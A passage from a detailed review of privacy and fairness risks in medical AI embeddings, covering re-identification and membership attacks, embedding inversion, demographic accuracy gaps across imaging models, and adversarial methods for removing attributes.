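The way the scans were prepared may explain part of this. Before AnatCL processes a scan, software warps the brain image to fit a standard template. Men's brains are larger on average, so warping may remove size as a clue to sex while keeping finer details that distinguish individuals. SAM-Med3D's scans were not warped this way. The study can't confirm this explanation, because the encoders also differ in design, training data and training task.

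Tai also found that the two risks can respond differently to the same defence. Adding heavy random noise to BIOT embeddings reduced the share of EEG segments matched to the right person from 92% to 26%. It also lowered the score for spectral features from 0.84 to 0.35, but an attacker could still infer a good deal.

Brain scans can be linked without deep learning. When Bajar and colleagues replaced the embeddings with 15 standard anatomical measurements, the attack matched 75.0% of scans in OASIS-2 and 99.9% in MIRIAD. Brain anatomy is evidently distinctive, and most of these encoders preserve enough of it to identify a person.

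MIRIAD was the easier collection because it has fewer people, more scans per person and shorter gaps between scans. With only two to five scans kept per person, SAM-Med3D's match rate fell from 77.5% to 59.1%, while the other encoders' rates stayed above 90%.

The test also made the attacker's task easier because every scan had at least one other scan of the same person in the search set. A real attacker often wouldn't know whether the person was in the set, and the search returns a closest match either way. Before acting on a match, the attacker would have to tell a real one from a chance resemblance.

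Linkability, the team's second metric, is a more direct measure of this. It measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how clearly similarity scores for two scans of the same person separate from scores for scans of two different people. In OASIS-2, it was 0.93 for AnatCL and 0.26 for SAM-Med3D. A hospital with repeated scans of its own patients could calculate linkability before releasing any embeddings.

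### The dispute over retinal images and chest X-rays

*Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models* (Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) reported lower rates for other kinds of image. The researchers used embeddings from foundation models to re-identify patients in 40.3% of cases from colour photographs of the retina, 46.3% from cross-sectional retinal scans (optical coherence tomography, or OCT) and 25.9% from chest X-rays. Networks trained specifically to match patients reached 82.3%, 93.9% and 63.7%, respectively.

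Engelmann, Wagner and colleagues replied in the same journal, *npj Digital Medicine*, in 2026. Their title attributes the apparent re-identification to near-identical images, not to the foundation models. For Bajar and colleagues, the issue is whether some of the matches reflect how the images were taken and simple image similarity. They also note that the original study didn't define a threat model.

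Two photographs of an eye taken seconds apart share the same lighting, framing and blur, so almost any method of comparison would pair them. If such pairs explain the results, the attack works only for someone who holds a near-copy of the hospital's image. This possibility is a good reason to doubt that the published rates apply to an ordinary attacker, since few outsiders have such a copy. It doesn't show that the embeddings are private, because anyone with a near-copy can still find the match.

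Near-identical images can't explain the brain results, at least in OASIS-2, where AnatCL matched 92% of scans taken a year or more apart. Whether they explain the retinal results is still open. *Revealing Eye-dentity* (Seibel, Brügge and colleagues, 2026) studied re-identification from OCT scans within one device and across devices, and concluded that foundation models enable it. A high rate within one device wouldn't settle the question, because two scans from the same machine can be near-copies, which is much less likely for scans from different machines.

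Chest X-rays contain enough information to identify people. In *Deep learning-based patient re-identification…*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained a network to judge whether two X-rays came from the same person. It had an AUROC of 0.994 and classified 95.6% of pairs correctly. But judging a pair is much easier than searching a database. If a network wrongly accepted 4% of pairs from different people, a search through the X-rays of 30,000 strangers would return about 1,200 false matches.

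In a March 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, a group led by Rui Santos is more optimistic about the risk. According to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*, the group argues that predicting someone's age, sex or ethnicity doesn't identify them, and that linkage is unlikely "without deliberate intent and substantial auxiliary data". The group still considers the risk real, and proposes audits, new rules and safeguards in the models. The Week's *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026) presents the same commentary mainly as a warning.

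The point about auxiliary data is strong, since every linkage attack here depends on reference records, but the point about intent is weaker, because attacks are deliberate by definition. Sex and age don't identify anyone in a large group, but they can make a search much easier. Knowing a person's sex roughly halves the number of candidates, and knowing their age to within five years may cut it by another factor of ten or more.

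### How success falls as the search grows

Matching someone within a group of 69 or 150 people is poor evidence of how well a search through a whole hospital's patients would work. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* similarly argues that matching rates in studies of face recognition from brain scans don't translate directly into the likelihood of real-life re-identification.

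*Cross-modal linkage risk in clinical vision-language models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues, 2026) reports that search size has a large effect on a different kind of linkage, matching an X-ray to the radiologist's report on it. A hospital might share X-rays but withhold the reports, which contain much more detail. Vision-language models embed both images and text, and their training brings an X-ray and its report close together. An attacker with a collection of unlinked reports could therefore embed them all and pick the one closest to the X-ray.

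The team used public collections in which the correct pairs of X-rays and reports are already known, so matching them harms nobody. The table shows the share of X-rays for which BioViL-T, the most specialised of the four models, placed the correct report closest.

| Reports in the search | Boston X-rays | Stanford X-rays | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15.4% | 7.3% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 3.3% | 1.2% | 0.1% |
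| 10,000 | 0.50% | 0.15% | 0.01% |
| All (43,793 or 29,296) | 0.15% | 0.05% | 0.002% or 0.003% |

With 10,000 reports to choose from, the attack on the Boston X-rays picked the right one 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times better than guessing. The embeddings therefore preserve a link between an X-ray and its own report, but an attacker who trusts the top match will almost always be wrong.

Shared diagnoses explain only part of the link. When the team filled the search, as far as possible, with reports that listed the same findings as the right one, the success rate among 10,000 Boston reports fell from 0.50% to 0.34%. Specialised training also mattered a lot. CLIP, a general model trained on internet images and captions, found the right report among 100 only 1.2% of the time.

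The attack works better when there are fewer reports to search, so an attacker could first infer the patient's sex and age from the embedding and exclude the reports that don't match. *Reidentification of Participants in Shared Clinical Data Sets* describes this combination of attribute inference and linkage but does not test it. Probes predict sex and age accurately enough from many kinds of embedding to make this attack plausible.

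Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues also tried to weaken the link. They kept both encoders frozen and retrained only the final layers that align images with text, using differential privacy, a method that adds noise. In the search through 10,000 Boston reports, the rate fell by 61.8%, while linear probes for 14 X-ray findings worked almost as well as before (the average AUROC fell from 0.796 to 0.794). However, if the hospital releases embeddings from before the retrained layers, an attacker can restore the link by applying the original public layers.

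### Rebuilding text from its embedding

An attacker who can rebuild the original input doesn't need to decide in advance which attribute to look for. Such reconstruction is most advanced for text. In the best-known method, vec2text (2023), one network generates a candidate text from the released embedding. The attacker then embeds the candidate and compares the result with the released embedding. A second network uses the difference to revise the candidate, and these steps repeat until the match stops improving.

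In its best reported result, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token passages (a token is a word or part of one). Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, adapted it to newer commercial models. They used 800 texts per category, each 60 to 80 characters long, and counted a recovery as exact even if capitalization or leading or trailing spaces differed.

The attack recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts, 24.5% of general prompts and 14.4% of Wikipedia passages from embeddings made by OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It recovered 31.6%, 18.5% and 9.9% from those made by Mistral's mistral-embed. Training the two networks for the OpenAI model took about 62 hours on five graphics processors, an amount of computing available to many companies and universities.

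The striking health result came from instructions and questions for a chatbot that contained words such as "disease" or "doctor", not from patient records. Many may have followed a common pattern such as "What are the symptoms of…", and a language model can complete much of such a sentence without any embedding. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how well their networks would do without the embedding, so it's unclear how much of the 47.4% came from it. They also didn't measure how well the networks recovered names, numbers or personal attributes.

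Rebuilding a whole hospital note from one embedding would be harder, because a note is much longer than 80 characters. But search systems commonly split documents into short passages and store an embedding of each, which may make the attack easier. The attack could probably also be improved, since the researchers allowed only five rounds of correction and didn't keep several guesses at each step.

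The evidence for images is more limited. The method in *Automatic Personal Identification Using a Single MRI Slice* stores numerical descriptions of small parts of a scan. The paper says it is unclear whether reconstruction methods developed for ordinary photographs would work on medical images. These descriptions are an older technique and differ from a modern encoder's embeddings, so the paper provides little evidence about the X-ray file in the hospital example.

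### Training records and the patients most at risk

Membership inference usually targets a trained model, not a released embedding. If a cancer clinic trained the model on its own patients' records, an attacker who learns that someone's record was in the training data also learns that the person was a patient there.

Tonekaboni and colleagues examined memorisation more broadly, running six tests on EHRMamba2, a model trained on the coded health records of patients at a Boston hospital. In the first test, they gave the model part of a training patient's record and compared its continuation with the real one. The match was closer when they supplied more of the record. But the closest matches were mostly short sequences of routine laboratory tests with normal values, which reveal little about anyone.

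The second test, which produced the mental health figures above, looked only for sensitive diagnoses. Given only demographic details such as age and sex, the model flagged nobody, so it didn't reveal a diagnosis to someone who knew only those details. Given more of the record, it flagged some patients for good medical reasons. For example, it predicted HIV for a patient who had a very low count of one type of immune cell, as is common in people with HIV.

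In a more worrying case, the record described a 48-year-old with a history of falls who had made a short visit to the emergency department. Alcohol abuse appeared in 31% of the generated futures, although nothing obvious in the record pointed to it. The model may have memorized this patient's data, or it may have learned that falls and alcohol abuse often go together. The researchers marked such cases for further tests, because they couldn't tell from the prediction alone which explanation was right.

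Average results can also hide serious risks to individuals. If an attack identifies 10 of 10,000 people with certainty and guesses at random for the rest, its overall accuracy is 50.05%, which looks like failure. Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought* reports that earlier membership attacks on medical models had done no better than chance.

*Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) measured the risk to each patient by attacking diagnostic models built on seven established datasets, including images, electrocardiograms and health records. Hellmich (2026) reports for the Technical University of Munich that the attacks failed for a large proportion of the data but linked some patients to the models with nearly 100% certainty.

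Patients with distinctive data were the most exposed, and Nature Asia (2026) adds that successful attacks became more common as models grew larger. A likely reason is that a model can learn about a typical patient from thousands of similar ones, but about a very unusual patient only from that person's own record. A larger model has more room to store these unusual records.

The risk also differed between patient groups. Digital Health Insights reported that in one emergency department dataset, records from Black patients were 31% more common among the highest-risk records than in the dataset as a whole. Records from patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans with low incomes, were 126% more common, and those from cancer patients were 18% more common.

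These results concern diagnostic models, so they apply to the hospital's collapsed-lung detector more than to its file of embeddings. A linear head with 769 numbers has little room to memorise anyone, and on the pattern Knolle and colleagues found, it should be safer than a large network trained on the same patients. Tai tested membership attacks on small classifiers trained on frozen EEG embeddings and found AUROCs between 0.50 and 0.70. Those are averages too, so they can't rule out a high risk for a few people. The same EEG embeddings exposed spectral features clearly, which means that a hospital could pass a membership test and still release embeddings that reveal a great deal. (Askari and Golnari test directly whether encoding demographics predicts membership risk.)

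### Real attacks

All of these attacks are simulations on research data. None of the studies documents a real case in which someone used released embeddings to discover a patient's identity or illness.

Catalán Flores, Gómez-Rico Junquero and Jiménez Gómez report on a competition that offered participants money to re-identify patients in pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. The competition used medical images instead of embeddings. Nobody succeeded, although the exercise exposed minor weaknesses in free-text fields and three-dimensional reconstructions. This is somewhat reassuring about outsiders who have only the released data. It is much weaker evidence about someone who also holds a named scan of the same patient, the situation in which the brain MRI attack worked so well.

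The lack of documented cases is also weak evidence of safety. An attacker who has copied a file of embeddings can run a probe on a private computer, and neither the hospital nor the patient could detect this. An insurer that raised someone's premium after such an inference would have no reason to explain where the information came from.

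## Accuracy gaps between groups in systems built on embeddings

A fairness audit compares a system's errors between groups of patients. It requires only the system's predictions, the true diagnoses and each patient's group, so it can show that a detector misses disease more often in one group, but not whether the embedding is the cause.

### How two fairness measures can disagree

The simplest measure is subgroup AUROC, the AUROC within one group. It measures only how well a detector ranks ill patients above healthy ones, but a working detector also needs a threshold above which it flags a patient. At that threshold, the false-negative rate is the share of ill patients it does not flag, and the false-positive rate is the share of healthy patients it flags.

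The underdiagnosis rate is the share of ill patients whom a system declares healthy. For a detector of a single disease, this is the false-negative rate. Many X-ray systems also predict the label "no finding", meaning the image looks normal. An ill patient who gets this label is a false positive for "no finding", so audits often report underdiagnosis as that label's false-positive rate.

Suppose a detector for collapsed lung gives each X-ray a score from 1 to 4 and flags scores of 3 and 4. The counts below are invented, with 100 patients in each column.

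| Score | Younger, ill | Younger, healthy | Older, ill | Older, healthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 10 |
| 3 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| 1 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Each age group has 10,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The ill patient scores higher in 7,200 pairs and ties in 2,100. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (7,200 + 1,050) / 10,000 = 0.825 in both groups. But the detector misses 40% of the ill younger patients and 10% of the ill older ones, and it falsely flags 10% of the healthy younger patients and 40% of the healthy older ones.

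Younger patients' scores are just one point lower. If the hospital flagged younger patients at scores of 2 or higher, both groups would have the same error rates, without any change to the embedding. A gap in AUROC is harder to fix, because moving a threshold doesn't improve the ranking.

### An early audit of an X-ray encoder

*Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models* tested Google's CXR Foundation encoder on 127,118 chest X-rays from 42,884 Stanford patients. The researchers trained a linear head and two small neural networks on the frozen embeddings and compared them with a conventional network trained in full on the same X-rays. They resampled the test data to balance race, age and how common each disease was.

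They set each detector's threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% overall, then calculated

J = sensitivity − false-positive rate

for each group. J is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one that flags ill and healthy patients equally often. For "no finding", J was 6.8% to 7.8% lower for women than the average over all groups. For pleural effusion, or fluid around the lungs, it was 10.7% to 11.6% lower for Black patients. From the published figures, the corresponding losses for the conventional network were about 3% and 5%.

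These percentages are relative losses in J, so they look larger than the differences in AUROC. With the linear head, the AUROC for effusion was 0.81 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. The detector found 62% of effusions in Black patients and 73% in White patients, but it raised false alarms less often for Black patients (17% against 21%). The shared threshold therefore explains part of the gap, and poorer ranking explains the rest.

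Sex and race also separated more clearly in the foundation model's embeddings. Glocker and colleagues compared groups along the three main directions in which the embeddings varied, and 10 of 12 comparisons showed a significant difference, against 4 of 12 for the conventional network. This stronger encoding doesn't necessarily explain the larger gaps. For collapsed lung, the same embeddings worked best for Black patients, with a J of 0.53 against 0.44 for White patients. If encoded race caused the gap for effusion, it's unclear why the gap would reverse for collapsed lung.

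The two models differed in other ways too. More than 700,000 of the foundation model's roughly 800,000 training X-rays came from India, and its encoder stayed frozen. The encoder's training also used disease labels, so the audit provides evidence about shared embeddings in general but little evidence about self-supervision.

### Age gaps in six models trained on X-rays and reports

Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, audited six models trained to match images with text. These models can detect a disease without a trained head. The researchers embedded each X-ray and two phrases, one naming the disease and one stating that there were no findings, and calculated the probability of disease from the X-ray's similarity to each phrase.

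On 8,950 X-rays from the Boston collection, the mean AUROC over six conditions ranged from 0.54 to 0.83, depending on the model. Performance gaps between age groups were generally larger than those by sex or race. Results for Asian patients and patients aged 18 to 25 were sometimes much better or worse than for others, but these estimates were very uncertain because few patients in either group had each disease.

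The clearest accuracy gaps were between age groups, even though sex was the easiest attribute to predict from the embeddings. Small neural networks used as probes predicted sex with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97, compared with 0.77 to 0.84 for age and 0.67 to 0.80 for race.

Sourget and colleagues also found signs of a shortcut not based on demographics. Five of the six models detected collapsed lungs better in patients who already had chest tubes. This shortcut could indirectly create a demographic gap. If doctors X-rayed one group more often before treatment, a detector that relied on tubes would miss more collapsed lungs in that group, even if it ignored age, sex and race.

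*Demographic Bias of Expert-Level Vision-Language Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2024) audited CheXzero, one of the six models, and compared it with board-certified radiologists. The model's underdiagnosis gaps were significantly larger than the radiologists' for all three conditions compared. Adding demographic details to the text prompt reduced the gaps for some conditions, such as lung opacity, but not for others, such as pneumonia.

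### Missed disease in younger patients

The largest age gaps come from CT scans. *Benchmarking Multimodal Clinical Foundation Models to Reveal Significant Demographic Disparities* tested three frozen encoders on scans of patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The tasks were to diagnose the clot and to predict seven later outcomes. Underdiagnosis rates were 0.63 to 0.80 for patients aged 18 to 40, compared with 0.31 to 0.41 for those aged 75 to 90. The age gap was larger than the gaps by race or gender in all eight tasks.

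A better threshold wouldn't fully solve this problem. A companion paper on the same data, *A Fairness Audit of Medical Imaging Foundation Models*, reports an AUROC of only 0.508 among younger patients for two of the encoders, which is close to guessing. All three encoders were also weak overall, with AUROCs of 0.680 to 0.684 for diagnosing clots, compared with 0.721 for an older model built for this task. A detector that finds little evidence of a clot in a scan may rely on signs of age instead, since clots become more common with age. It would then miss many clots in younger patients, though neither result proves that this happened.

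Adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to hide a chosen attribute, narrowed the gap for the MedImageInsight encoder from 0.333 to 0.069, while overall AUROC fell by only 0.011. The effect was unreliable for BiomedCLIP. Even for MedImageInsight, each age group's rate needs to be checked separately, because the gap also narrows if the detector misses more disease in older patients.

### The effect of a shared threshold

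In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues tested how often accuracy gaps between groups come from the decision threshold. They built 117 detectors, one for each pairing of nine public encoders with 13 chest X-ray findings. Each detector was a logistic regression on frozen embeddings. It used a single threshold for all patients, chosen to catch 80% of cases in a separate set of X-rays.

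At the Boston hospital, none of the 117 detectors had a statistically significant difference in AUROC between racial groups, but 107 had a significant difference in false-positive rate. Per 100 X-rays without the finding in question, the median detector gave 12 more false alarms for the group with the most than for the group with the fewest. At Stanford, 54 detectors had a significant difference in false-positive rate, and the median gap was 6 per 100.

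Groups with fewer false alarms also tended to have more missed findings, as in the invented table. Among Boston patients under 40, the detectors typically flagged 13% of healthy X-rays from Hispanic patients and 28% of those from White patients. They caught 50% of the findings in Hispanic patients and 70% in White patients. Separate thresholds for each group might narrow such gaps, although Lotfinia and colleagues didn't try this.

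*Who Gets Missed in the Tail?* (2026), a study of rare X-ray findings, retrained its detector to give more weight to rare findings in small groups, then changed the thresholds. On one dataset, the false-negative rate in the worst-served age group fell from 0.822 to 0.133. On the Boston X-rays, the improvement was much smaller, and the detector still missed most of the rare findings.

The detectors may have ranked some groups less well than others even without significant differences in AUROC. A difference typically had to be about 0.08 in the Boston data and about 0.065 at Stanford to reach significance, so the test could have missed a gap like the 0.03 that Glocker and colleagues found for effusion. The results for age differed from those for race. Within hospitals, 64 of the 117 detectors had significant age differences in AUROC, which fits the poor ranking of younger patients on CT scans.

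### Does self-supervised training narrow the gaps?

Self-supervised training might make a system fairer because it doesn't use human labels, which can contain biases. Yfantidou, Spathis and colleagues (2024), in *Using Self-supervised Learning Can Improve Model Fairness*, found some support for this. They trained a small network by contrastive learning, fine-tuned it on labels, and compared it with a similar network trained only on labels. The tasks were to predict deaths in intensive care, detect sleep from a wrist sensor, and detect depression from phone and activity data.

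Their measure was "parity deviation", or |1 − r|, where r is the ratio of a rate in one group to the same rate in another. If a model misses 12% of cases in one group and 10% in the other, r is 1.2 and the deviation is 0.2. They averaged this over several error rates and attributes. With self-supervised training, the average fell from 0.24 to 0.21 for deaths and from 0.23 to 0.17 for depression. It did not change significantly for sleep.

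The improvement for deaths came with only a small drop in AUROC, from 0.84 to 0.83. The result for depression is much less useful because both models, with AUROCs of 0.53 and 0.52, did little better than random guessing, which would also treat every group equally.

The gain also depended on fine-tuning. The best version froze only the middle of the encoder's three layers and retrained the other two, so the result doesn't directly apply to a hospital that shares frozen embeddings. On the intensive-care data, a fully frozen version did worse than the label-trained network on the ratio of false-positive rates between men and women (2.19 versus 1.34), but better on the ratio between the two age groups (1.03 versus 1.32).

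Yfantidou and colleagues also found that the distance between the most typical patients of different demographic groups was 70% larger in the self-supervised model's embeddings than in the label-trained network's. Yet the self-supervised model had smaller error gaps between groups, which fits poorly with the idea that encoding demographic groups more strongly makes a system less fair.

Evidence from other medical images is mixed. HealthITAnalytics' *Self-supervised foundation models mitigate bias in histopathology AI* describes a 2024 study of tissue slides that found gaps of 3% to 16% between racial groups, depending on the task, and reported that self-supervised encoders reduced bias. *How Fair are Medical Imaging Foundation Models?* compared six encoders trained with and without labels and found that they consistently performed worse for women.

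Later tests on X-rays found little benefit. In *Foundation Models Fail to Close Fairness Gaps in Medical AI*, Khosravi, Khosravi and colleagues (2025) used 243,331 X-rays to measure the gap between Black and White patients in the false-positive rate for "no finding". The gap was 0.071 for a conventional network and 0.085 for heads built on the self-supervised encoder RAD-DINO.

In the most direct test, Lotfinia and colleagues trained 22 encoders, some by contrastive learning on unlabelled X-rays, some on disease labels and some on radiology reports. Nearly all the detectors built on them had significant gaps in false-positive rates between racial groups, regardless of how the encoders were trained. Training on equal numbers of X-rays from each group didn't help. The median gap was 0.096 with balanced data, 0.092 for the public encoders and 0.093 for an untrained network with random weights.

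The random network makes it hard to attribute these gaps to what encoders learn in pre-training, but it doesn't show that the detectors ignored race. A network with random weights still preserves much of the information in an image, so a classifier might also pick up race, or features correlated with it, from its output.

### Assumptions about users in language models

A language model can also treat people differently in ways that don't count as errors, such as by giving men and women different advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, studied this in Magistral, Qwen3, GPT-OSS and OLMo2, using models with 1 to 24 billion parameters. They wrote 2,500 messages in which a user states their gender, their race, and whether they are rich or poor. The messages also mention people with other traits, so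 a probe must learn to pick out the user's traits.

Linear probes on the models' internal vectors predicted all three traits with AUROCs above 0.98 in the three larger models and above 0.92 in OLMo2. Each probe defines a direction along which one group scores high and the other low.

The researchers then applied the same probes to messages that only hinted at the user's gender or race. On Magistral, the probes predicted a first name's usual gender with an AUROC of 0.989 and a surname's more common race with an AUROC of 0.984. When a user mentioned an occupation, the predicted gender closely followed the share of women in that job in American statistics, with rank correlations of 0.79 to 0.87 in the three larger models. For OLMo2, whose training text is public, the predictions also matched how often that text described women in each job.

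To test whether these directions affect what a model writes, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti changed them during text generation:

h ← h + αv

where h is the internal vector, v is the direction for a trait and α sets the strength and sign of the change. They asked each model to guess whether the user's parents came from France or Nigeria and repeated the question 100 times at each strength. As α increased along the race direction, the answers shifted steadily from one country to the other. The gender direction similarly changed guesses about the user's first name, and the wealth direction changed guesses about their neighbourhood.

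In a separate test of career advice, GPT-OSS and GPT-5 chose between a stereotypically male job and a stereotypically female job for a user, across 200 pairs of jobs. In one version, the user stated their gender. In the other, the model's stored "memory" mentioned a sport the user played. GPT-5 refused to answer more than 98% of the questions that stated a gender, but it answered when given only the sport. It recommended the stereotypically male job 82.7% of the time to users who played male-associated sports and 62.5% of the time to users who played female-associated sports.

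That is a difference of about 20 percentage points, or about 45 if the 62.5% refers to stereotypically female jobs. The second reading fits the paper's methods and figure caption, which describe the measure as the share of recommendations that are stereotypical. In another test, GPT-OSS suggested dance and zumba about twice as often to users with female-sounding names.

The steering experiment gives good evidence that the directions affect guesses about a user's background, but it doesn't show that they cause the difference in career advice, because the researchers didn't steer the models during the career test. A model could have learned a direct association between boxing and engineering from its training text, without using the gender direction. Steering GPT-OSS during the career test would help settle this. The study also used artificial messages, two categories per trait and mostly American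 stereotypes, so the size of the effect in ordinary conversations is unknown.

### Other causes of a gap

Patient groups differ in many ways, and several of these differences can produce an accuracy gap by themselves, so even a clear gap doesn't show that the encoded attribute caused it.

Gaps between groups can reflect how common the condition is in each group. In the intensive-care data that Yfantidou and colleagues used, 16.0% of patients aged 65 or over died, against 9.8% of younger ones. A perfect model would flag exactly the patients who died, so the share flagged would be 1.6 times as high in the older group. One of the ratios in their average compares these shares, so a perfect model would score as unfair on it. Miss rates depend less directly on prevalence, but older patients may get more false alarms, because those without a given disease may have others that look similar.

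Labels can also be less accurate for some groups. Labels for X-ray collections usually come from software that extracts them from radiologists' reports. *Evaluating the Performance and Bias of Natural Language Processing Tools* compared the labels from four such tools with labels from three radiologists. The tools made the most errors for patients over 80, with an average error rate of 15.8%, according to AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays*. An audit that used these labels would count some of a detector's correct answers as mistakes.

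To measure how much labels matter, Khosravi and colleagues replaced labels from rule-based software with labels that a language model extracted from the same reports. The race gaps shrank by 18% to 24% and the age gaps by 35% to 46%. Changing the labels reduced the gaps more than the choice of encoder did, though most of each gap remained.

Hospitals also image different groups of patients in different ways. Very ill patients often have their X-rays in bed, which gives a different view and usually a poorer image. *Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (2026) found few large gaps by age, sex or race in one brain-imaging model, and the main gaps were between scanner manufacturers. If one group of patients were scanned on older machines more often, a gap between scanners would look like a demographic gap.

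Mixing hospitals can have the same effect. When Lotfinia and colleagues pooled all their patients, 40 of the 117 detectors had a significant race difference in AUROC, but none did within either hospital. AUROC gaps between insurance groups also disappeared when they compared patients of similar age, partly because people on Medicare are mostly old. However, the smaller groups in that comparison made gaps harder to detect.

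Small samples can create apparent gaps as well as hide real ones. Even if a detector works equally well for everyone, the measured difference between the best and worst of several groups is almost always above zero. Repeated images of the same patient make this worse, because they don't provide independent evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues shuffled the race labels among patients, so that any gap was due to chance. A test that treated every X-ray as independent found a significant difference in false-positive rates 52% of the time, instead of the expected 5%. Treating each patient as one unit reduced this to 5.2%.

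An audit that finds no gap is ambiguous for similar reasons. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of audit tools for clinical risk models, notes that an audit can produce this result because there is no gap, because it examined the wrong features, or because the group was too small for the test to detect a gap.

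## Methods for removing an attribute from embeddings

A hospital that wants to release X-ray embeddings without revealing which patients had a chest tube can try to remove that information first. Developers can train the encoder so that its embeddings reveal less of it, or they can edit the embeddings after the encoder produces them. Both are forms of concept erasure, which changes embeddings so that a specified class of classifiers can no longer predict a chosen attribute from them.

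### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, the encoder trains alongside a second network, the adversary, which predicts the attribute from the embedding. The better the adversary does, the larger the encoder's penalty:

encoder minimises L_task − λ · L_adv

adversary minimises L_adv

L_task is the loss on the encoder's main task, L_adv is the adversary's prediction loss, and λ sets the weight given to hiding the attribute. If half of the patients are women, an adversary that can only guess their sex has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69. Training raises the adversary's loss towards that level.

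Developers usually train the encoder and the adversary together, with a gradient reversal layer between them. The layer passes the embedding to the adversary unchanged. When training works backwards through the networks to calculate how each weight should change, the layer flips the sign of the gradient it passes to the encoder. The encoder's weights then change in a way that makes the attribute harder to predict rather than easier.

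The known weakness of adversarial removal is that the encoder only has to defeat the adversary it trains against. Suppose one number in the embedding is 1 for women and −1 for men, and the adversary has learned to use it. If the encoder swaps the signs, the adversary is wrong about everyone, but sex is as easy to read as before. The adversary then relearns the code, the encoder changes it again, and training may end before the adversary catches up. An attacker who trains a new classifier on the finished embeddings has a fixed code to learn, and can use a more flexible classifier than the adversary was. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, describe adversarial removal as often incomplete and hard to train. This practical problem is separate from the earlier argument that censoring can fail in principle.

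### Adversaries for scans, tables, voices and notes

Four studies used adversaries, each on a different kind of data. Zheng, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Medical AI*, converted chest CT embeddings into new ones that should reveal less. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, trained a model for tabular data. *Causally Disentangled Contrastive Learning for Multilingual Speaker Embeddings* tried to protect the voice embeddings described earlier, and Liu and colleagues tried to protect the discharge-note vectors, also described earlier. The table shows roughly the strongest protection each method achieved.

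| Data | Attribute, before → after | Main task, before → after | Nonlinear attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest CT | Sex, AUROC 0.999 → 0.669 | Lung cancer within a year, accuracy 0.986 → 0.986 | Not tried |
| Census tables | Gender, age and race, mean AUROC 0.746 → 0.542 | 120 prediction tasks, accuracy 0.770 → 0.688 | Tried |
| Voices, adversary only | Gender, accuracy 0.90 → 0.67 | Matching speakers, AUROC about 0.82 → 0.62 | Tried |
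| Voices, bottleneck | Gender, accuracy 0.90 → 0.58 | Matching speakers, AUROC about 0.82 → 0.53 | Tried |
| Discharge notes | Recorded race, accuracy 0.230 → 0.203 | Summary quality (ROUGE-L) 14.90 → 14.54 | Tried |

In the CT study, a small network reduced each embedding from 1,408 numbers to 500 and was trained against an adversary that tried to predict sex and age. Zheng and colleagues conclude that this effectively eliminates the demographic information, but sex could still be predicted with an AUROC of 0.669, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing, and a nonlinear attacker might have done better. The protection of age looks stronger. The average error in predicted age rose from 2.7 to 4.2 years, while guessing the middle of the trial's age range for everyone would give an error of about 5 years if all ages were equally common.

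The unchanged accuracy for lung cancer is weak evidence that the embeddings kept their medical value. Few people in a screening trial develop cancer within a year, so a classifier that never predicts cancer is almost always right. The AUROC, a better measure here, rose slightly.

Zheng and colleagues also simulated sabotage by flipping the cancer labels of one sex in the training data. As more of the men's labels were flipped, the difference between the sexes in the share of cancers detected rose to nearly 1 with the original embeddings but never exceeded 0.046 with the debiased ones. This makes sense because a classifier that can barely tell men from women can't easily learn a separate rule for men. However, the difference would also be small if the classifier found few cancers in either sex.

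FairTFM, a model for tables, takes a table of labelled examples and predicts the labels of new rows without further training. Its developers pre-trained it on 300,000 synthetic tables, choosing one column at random in each as the attribute to hide. A bank could later mark gender as sensitive in its own table, and the model is designed to hide it.

Kenfack and colleagues tried to predict the attributes from the embeddings with XGBoost, which is nonlinear, although a table caption labels it a linear probe. The AUROC of 0.542 is close to chance, but it is an average over gender, age and race for one income task in Alabama, so one of the three attributes could still be easier to predict. The accuracy figures cover all 120 American census survey tasks.

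The loss of accuracy is also hard to attribute to the adversary, because the comparison model, TabPFNv2.5, is larger and more refined than the one FairTFM builds on. With a weaker adversary (λ of 0.7 instead of 25), FairTFM's accuracy was 0.729, and on ten tasks this version was about as accurate as the same small model trained without an adversary. Fairness improved substantially at the strongest setting, where the gap in true positive rate between groups was 0.025, compared with 0.098 for TabPFNv2.5.

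The voice results are less encouraging. As the adversary got stronger, the embeddings became worse at distinguishing speakers, their main purpose, but age and accent could still be predicted from them. With the strongest adversary, small neural networks predicted age group with 47% accuracy and accent with 41%, compared with 45% and 30% before debiasing.

The same study then tested a "causal bottleneck", which splits the encoder's output into two parts. The first part learns to predict gender, age and accent, while the second learns to prevent adversaries from predicting them. A penalty discourages the two parts from varying together, and the system uses only the second part to match speakers. This hid gender better, but speaker matching fell to about chance level. The bottleneck also did not consistently remove the information that nonlinear attackers could recover.

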